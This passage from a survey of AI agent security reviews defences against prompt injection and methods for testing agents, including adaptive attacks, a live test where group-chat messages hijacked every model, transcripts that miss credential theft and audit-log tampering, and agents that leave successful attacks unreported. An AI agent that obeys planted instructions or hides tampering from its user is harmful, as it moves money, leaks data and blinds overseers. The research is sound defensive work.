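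Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of isolation. Those comparisons are between a secure agent that gets no help and an undefended agent that acts freely, whereas real products often ask a person before acting. On this view, the fall from 86.5% to 36.5% in strict mode overstates the loss for a firm that already reviews every payment. The argument doesn't apply to agents that people run unattended, and it depends on users approving the right actions.

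Relaxing labels automatically would need fewer people. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries from each input. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced each tool call and drops the labels of the others, so even a strict rule then depends on an estimate that can be wrong. In tests on AgentDojo with an agent running on Qwen3 8B, a small open model, Sightline removed half of the label creep but missed a real influence in 3.9% of runs. With a rule like the one in FIDES, it let none of 34 attacks through, though a sample that small cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 8%.

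Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, keep fixed rules but give the agent more freedom within them. In their system, ELBA, the agent writes programs in Haskell, a language where a value's type can restrict how a program uses it. A firm could define a "trusted account" type that can come only from its supplier list, and a payment tool that accepts only that type. The software would then refuse to run any program that tried to pay an account number taken from an email.

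An ELBA program can also call the model again with its results so far, under the same restrictions or stricter ones. The agent can therefore adapt as it works, which CaMeL's single plan does not allow. Zhou and colleagues report that ELBA completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL across several models and attack settings. The developer still has to decide which sources to give the trusted type.

### Protecting private data without trusting the model

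CaMeL and FIDES need a trustworthy planning model and an honest request. GAAP, an execution environment that Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built for personal assistants, needs neither, but it protects only confidentiality. It keeps private details in its own database and tracks them as follows:

1. The user refers to a detail by name, for example "my date of birth", and leaves the value out of the request.
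2. The agent writes a program that looks up the value. GAAP attaches the item's name as a label and tracks it through the program.
3. Before each call to an outside service, GAAP works out who would receive which items. It relies on public descriptions of how each tool handles data, since an email, for instance, reveals its text to both the mail provider and the recipient.
4. If the user has already allowed that recipient to have that item, the call goes ahead. Otherwise GAAP asks the user and remembers the answer for later tasks.

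GAAP also logs what each service has received. Suppose the agent gives an airline the user's passport number to check in for a flight, and the user later asks the agent to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend. GAAP labels the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number and checks whether the friend is allowed to receive that number.

In tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to disclose private data without permission, including attacks that succeeded against other recent systems. It also lowered the share of completed tasks by up to 10%. The guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of the tools and on the user's answers, and it covers only disclosure through tool calls of data that GAAP can label. If the bookkeeper typed a password into the request, GAAP would treat the password as public.

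GAAP would not stop a false invoice either. The attacker's account number is not the firm's private data, so GAAP could allow the payment once the bookkeeper had let the payment provider receive the firm's details. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that protects integrity. The firm would then have to maintain two sets of rules, and the combined system would still have to determine whether an account number that arrived by email is trustworthy enough to pay.

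## How can an agent be tested against manipulation partway through a task?

A firm that adopts an isolation design can check it by altering one piece of the agent's state during a task and recording what the agent does next. PASB, the February 2026 benchmark that Wang and colleagues built to test the self-hosted agent OpenClaw, offers a precise way to describe such a test. It represents a task as a sequence of observations and actions:

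τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T)

Each observation o_t contains what the agent has to go on at step t, including the user's request, outside content, earlier tool results and retrieved memories. Each action a_t is either text or a tool call. An attack replaces one observation with an altered version:

o′_t = Inject(o_t; δ_t)

Here δ_t is what the attacker adds or changes. Everything before step t stays the same, so any later difference comes from δ_t or from the model's randomness. Repeated runs can separate these two causes.

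PASB plants canary strings, which are unique, made-up secrets, so that software can search the agent's output for them. This makes scoring quick, but the search misses secrets that the model rewords. Huang and colleagues found 100 leaks by reading outputs, and 12 of them were of this kind.

In the main experiment, the attacker altered the result of the agent's first tool call to make the agent use a particular high-risk tool next. The strongest of five attacks succeeded 53–67% of the time on three models from 2024. Delimiters around outside text lowered this to 26–34%. The agents called some tool in 94–99% of runs, but that figure includes calls the attacker wanted, so it doesn't show how often the agents still carried out the user's task.

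### Setting up a fair test

The more informative published tests follow roughly the same procedure. For the bookkeeper's agent, it might go like this:

1. Fix the attacker's access. Suppose the attacker can edit the agent's notes, but not the emails, the memory or the payment policy.
2. Let the agent read the invoices and write its notes, then pause it and change one item, the account number.
3. Run a control from the same point with a harmless edit, such as a reworded sentence.
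4. Restore the inbox, files, memory and accounts to their starting state, and repeat both versions many times.
5. Record separately whether money went to the wrong account, whether the agent paid the right invoice, and whether it told the bookkeeper about the discrepancy.

Without a control run on harmless input, a tester can mistake an agent's ordinary errors for a successful attack. In the LogJack tests, one model issued dangerous commands on 44% of harmless logs. Changing two things at once also makes it hard to tell which change affected the result. Chang and colleagues, for example, switched to a team of agents and rewrote the malicious instructions in the same test.

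When a test involves memory, the false entry must persist across sessions within a trial, then be removed before the next trial to restore the starting state. It also helps to score each stage separately, as MPBench does by counting entries written and entries used.

Testers often leave out whether the agent reported the tampering. In the Silent Egress tests, the agent's final answer gave no sign of the attack in 95% of the cases where the attack succeeded. An agent can also resist an attack without reporting it. The security company Reco gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. Opus 4.8 usually explained what it had noticed. If the bookkeeper's agent stopped without explanation, the false number would stay in the notes and nobody would know to look for it.

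### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo in 2024. It became the common base for these tests because it provides simulated accounts, tasks and scoring code, which take researchers the longest to build. Progent, FIDES, PRUDENTIA and ELBA all use it.

Testers can now learn little about leading models from the benchmark's original attacks, because planted instructions almost never worked on GPT-5.2 agents, even without a defence. The forged data that Choi and colleagues added to the benchmark often worked, however. The tasks and scoring are still useful, but testers need different attacks.

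If old attacks rarely succeed, the model may only have learned to recognise them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that developers should test a defence against attackers who know about it and adapt to it. Their own attacks broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

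*AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive injections on agents running GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. The adaptive attack succeeded about twice as often as the best earlier attack, which had a success rate of 14.5%. On open models, the average success rate rose from 38.2% to 58.1%. Two existing detectors cut the adaptive attack's success by only about half. The study's test set had 3,691 tasks and 277 tools for the attacker to target, compared with 629 cases and 30 tools in AgentDojo.

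The Italian institute AI4I (2026) found an even sharper contrast in tests of jailbreaks, in which the user rather than a planted document tries to get a forbidden answer. Fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that revised its request after each refusal, and it usually succeeded within one or two revisions. These rates don't apply to agents, but a test that used only templates would have missed almost every success.

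The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill and number of tries, so a low attack success rate can mean a strong defence or a poor attacker. Success rates from two adaptive tests are hard to compare unless the attackers had similar resources.

### A test with live email, chat and files

Tests with simulated accounts can also miss failures that depend on how real software delivers a message. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) therefore ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine in May for *LivePI*. They gave it a Gmail account, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack test accounts, a browser, local files and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker's five goals included forwarding a summary of private email, turning off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency.

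An attack counted as a success only if the planted text affected the run and the attacker's goal was achieved. GPT-5.3 judged each case, and the researchers also checked direct evidence of the outcome, such as sent email, transaction records and security settings. These checks matter because a model judge can make mistakes, and one of the tested models was from the same model family as the judge.

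| Where the attack was | Cases per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to code projects | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
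| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Attacks through group chats worked against every model because OpenClaw gave messages from any group member the user role, while tool results had a separate role. The attacker only had to be in the group and mention the agent, even if the agent's owner had never approved them. The models were, in a sense, obeying someone the software had presented as their user. A test that simulated the chat by delivering messages as tool results would not have revealed this flaw.

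The totals in the bottom row are therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable each model is. Group chats account for 15 of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures. Without them, its failure rate falls from 10.7% to 1.9% (3 of 154), while Gemini 3.1 Pro's falls only to 22.7%. The totals also depend on how many cases the researchers wrote for each channel, which is unrelated to how often attackers use that channel.

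Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they reported no repeated runs or margins of error. The attack succeeded in all four attempts on links to code projects, but four attempts are too few to rule out a much lower success rate.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.3-Codex with a defence that scans incoming text and then checks each tool call against rules. No attack reached its goal, but the researchers wrote seven of the rules for the resources their own attacks targeted, and the result assumes that the person reviewing calls refuses every malicious one. On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. These counts don't show how many tasks the agent completed.

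### Can a transcript serve as ground truth?

A transcript of the agent's messages and tool calls is the easiest record for a tester to keep, but some attacks never appear in it. In September, King, Zhang and colleagues compared transcripts with operating-system records in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). They ran Claude Code on Claude Haiku 4.5 through 4,047 sessions, each in a fresh container, an isolated environment discarded afterwards. Besides the transcript and the list of tools, they recorded requests from the agent's programs to the operating system, such as those to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Each session produced about 3,500 of them.

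Running each session in its own container lets a tester match every event to the right session. In a check with three sessions running at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong session's log.

They then gave ten detectors the transcript and tool list, the operating-system records, or both, and had them look for attacks. They scored each detector by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen session without a successful attack. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the detectors' average score for five of the twelve kinds of attack.

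| Attack | Transcript and tool list | Operating-system records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying credentials into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tampering with an audit log | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Running a planted command | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Planting references in retrieved documents | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The first attack read and copied the credentials without either step appearing in the transcript, because a model receives only what a tool returns, not a record of what the tool did. A test scored from transcripts alone would record such attacks as having failed. Planted references produced the opposite result, because they change what the agent reads and writes without causing unusual activity on the computer.

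The figures may understate what someone could learn from a transcript, because four of the ten detectors read only counts and similar features, not the wording. The audit-log row rests on just 11 successful attacks. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if a rule found traces of it in the saved records, so the study could not measure attacks that leave no trace in those records.

A tester has an advantage over an ordinary detector because the tester knows which item changed and where to look for the effect. King and colleagues found that a standard set of monitoring rules for servers scored only 0.57, but a tester who planted a decoy credential can watch the one file that contains it. Operating-system records would not be enough in the bookkeeper's case, because they would show an encrypted connection to the payment provider whichever account received the money. The tester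 would need the provider's record of the payment.

### What 160 failed attacks can prove

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command in Shah's 160 log trials, but its true rate of doing so could still be above zero. If each trial had the same independent probability p of success, the probability of 160 failures in a row would be (1 − p)¹⁶⁰. The usual 95% interval ends at the value of p for which this probability is 2.5%:

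(1 − p)¹⁶⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/160) ≈ 2.3%

A one-sided 95% limit uses 5% instead and gives 1.9%, close to the common shortcut of dividing three by the number of trials.

A rate this low can still matter if the attacker can keep trying. With a 2% chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A perfect record in 160 trials is therefore compatible with an attack that would probably succeed within 50 attempts.

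Both calculations assume independence, which isn't a safe assumption in either case. Shah's 160 trials consisted of five runs on each of 32 texts. If a model always responded to a given text in the same way, the repeats would add no information, and the upper limit would be about 10.9%, the same as for 32 trials. Repeats help a tester measure how consistently one attack works, but the tester needs more texts to learn how the model handles attacks in general.

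Repeated attacks on one target can also share a cause of failure. Suppose the average rate is 2% because one set-up in 50 always obeys the planted text and the other 49 never do. An attacker who tries 50 times on one set-up still has only a 2% chance of success. More generally, if p varies between set-ups, with an average of p̄, and attempts on each are otherwise independent, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

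1 − E[(1 − p)^N] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^N

where E is the average over set-ups. For someone repeating the same attack, 64% is therefore a ceiling. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed it, because the later attempts have a better chance than the first.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, show that repeated attacks can be far from independent. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts at that rate were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 79% by the eighth. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. These last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios and that the attacker never succeeded in some of them.

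Canale's adaptive attacker also succeeded less often than it would have if its attempts were independent. Against Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, its success rate was initially 22% and reached 56% within eight attempts, while independent attempts would have reached 86%. So if a developer reports only the first-attempt rate, readers can't work out the risk from a persistent attacker.

### What developers publish

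Several system cards, the reports that AI companies release with new models, now include prompt injection results. The table gives figures from Anthropic's cards, as reported by VentureBeat, *Prompt Injection Robustness* and Digital Applied (2026), and from an August update to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

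| Model | Task | Attempts and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browsing | No safeguards | 80.4% |
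| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browsing | With safeguards | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Using a computer | One attempt | 0.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browsing | No safeguards | 0.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browsing | With safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Various agent tasks | Average over attack attempts | 2.9–3.8% |

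The results for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 80.4%, so no single number describes how well it resists injection. In browsing, a customer who used the model without Anthropic's safeguards would have had much less protection.

Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was a clear improvement. On computer tasks, attacks succeeded on the first attempt about one fortieth as often as they did against Opus 4.6. Its 0.7% rate in the browser came from one success in 148, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.7%. If the coding rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are averages per attempt, they are less reassuring, because an attacker with 200 attempts could have a considerably higher chance of success than 0.41%.

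Some of OpenAI's attacks came from GPT-Red, a model the company trained to find prompt injections. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when the attack was in the user's message, but an average of 3.77% of the time when it was in material the agent read. A model's resistance to attacks from users is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to attacks in the material it reads, such as emails.

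These rates can't be used to rank the two companies' models, because each company chose its own tasks and attackers. A shared test would make the models easier to compare. According to Zhao and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also reports results on ART, a benchmark drawn from 1.8 million attacks that people submitted to a public competition. ART's owners keep most of it private so that developers cannot train models on the answers, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

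Independent results for Google's models include the live test of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Canale's attacks on Gemini 4. All the figures in the table predate GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to injection tests.

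The developers' rates cover only part of an agent's intermediate state. OpenAI's tests of indirect injection include emails, web pages, uploaded files, code projects and tool responses, but its definition requires the planted text to contain malicious instructions, which would exclude a forged sender's address with no instructions. None of the rates in the table measure what happens when an agent saves a false memory in one session and uses it in another, or when someone edits its notes or a compacted summary between steps.

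Testing the model alone also cannot show whether an agent is safe from a malicious router, so Fu and colleagues tested complete coding agents.
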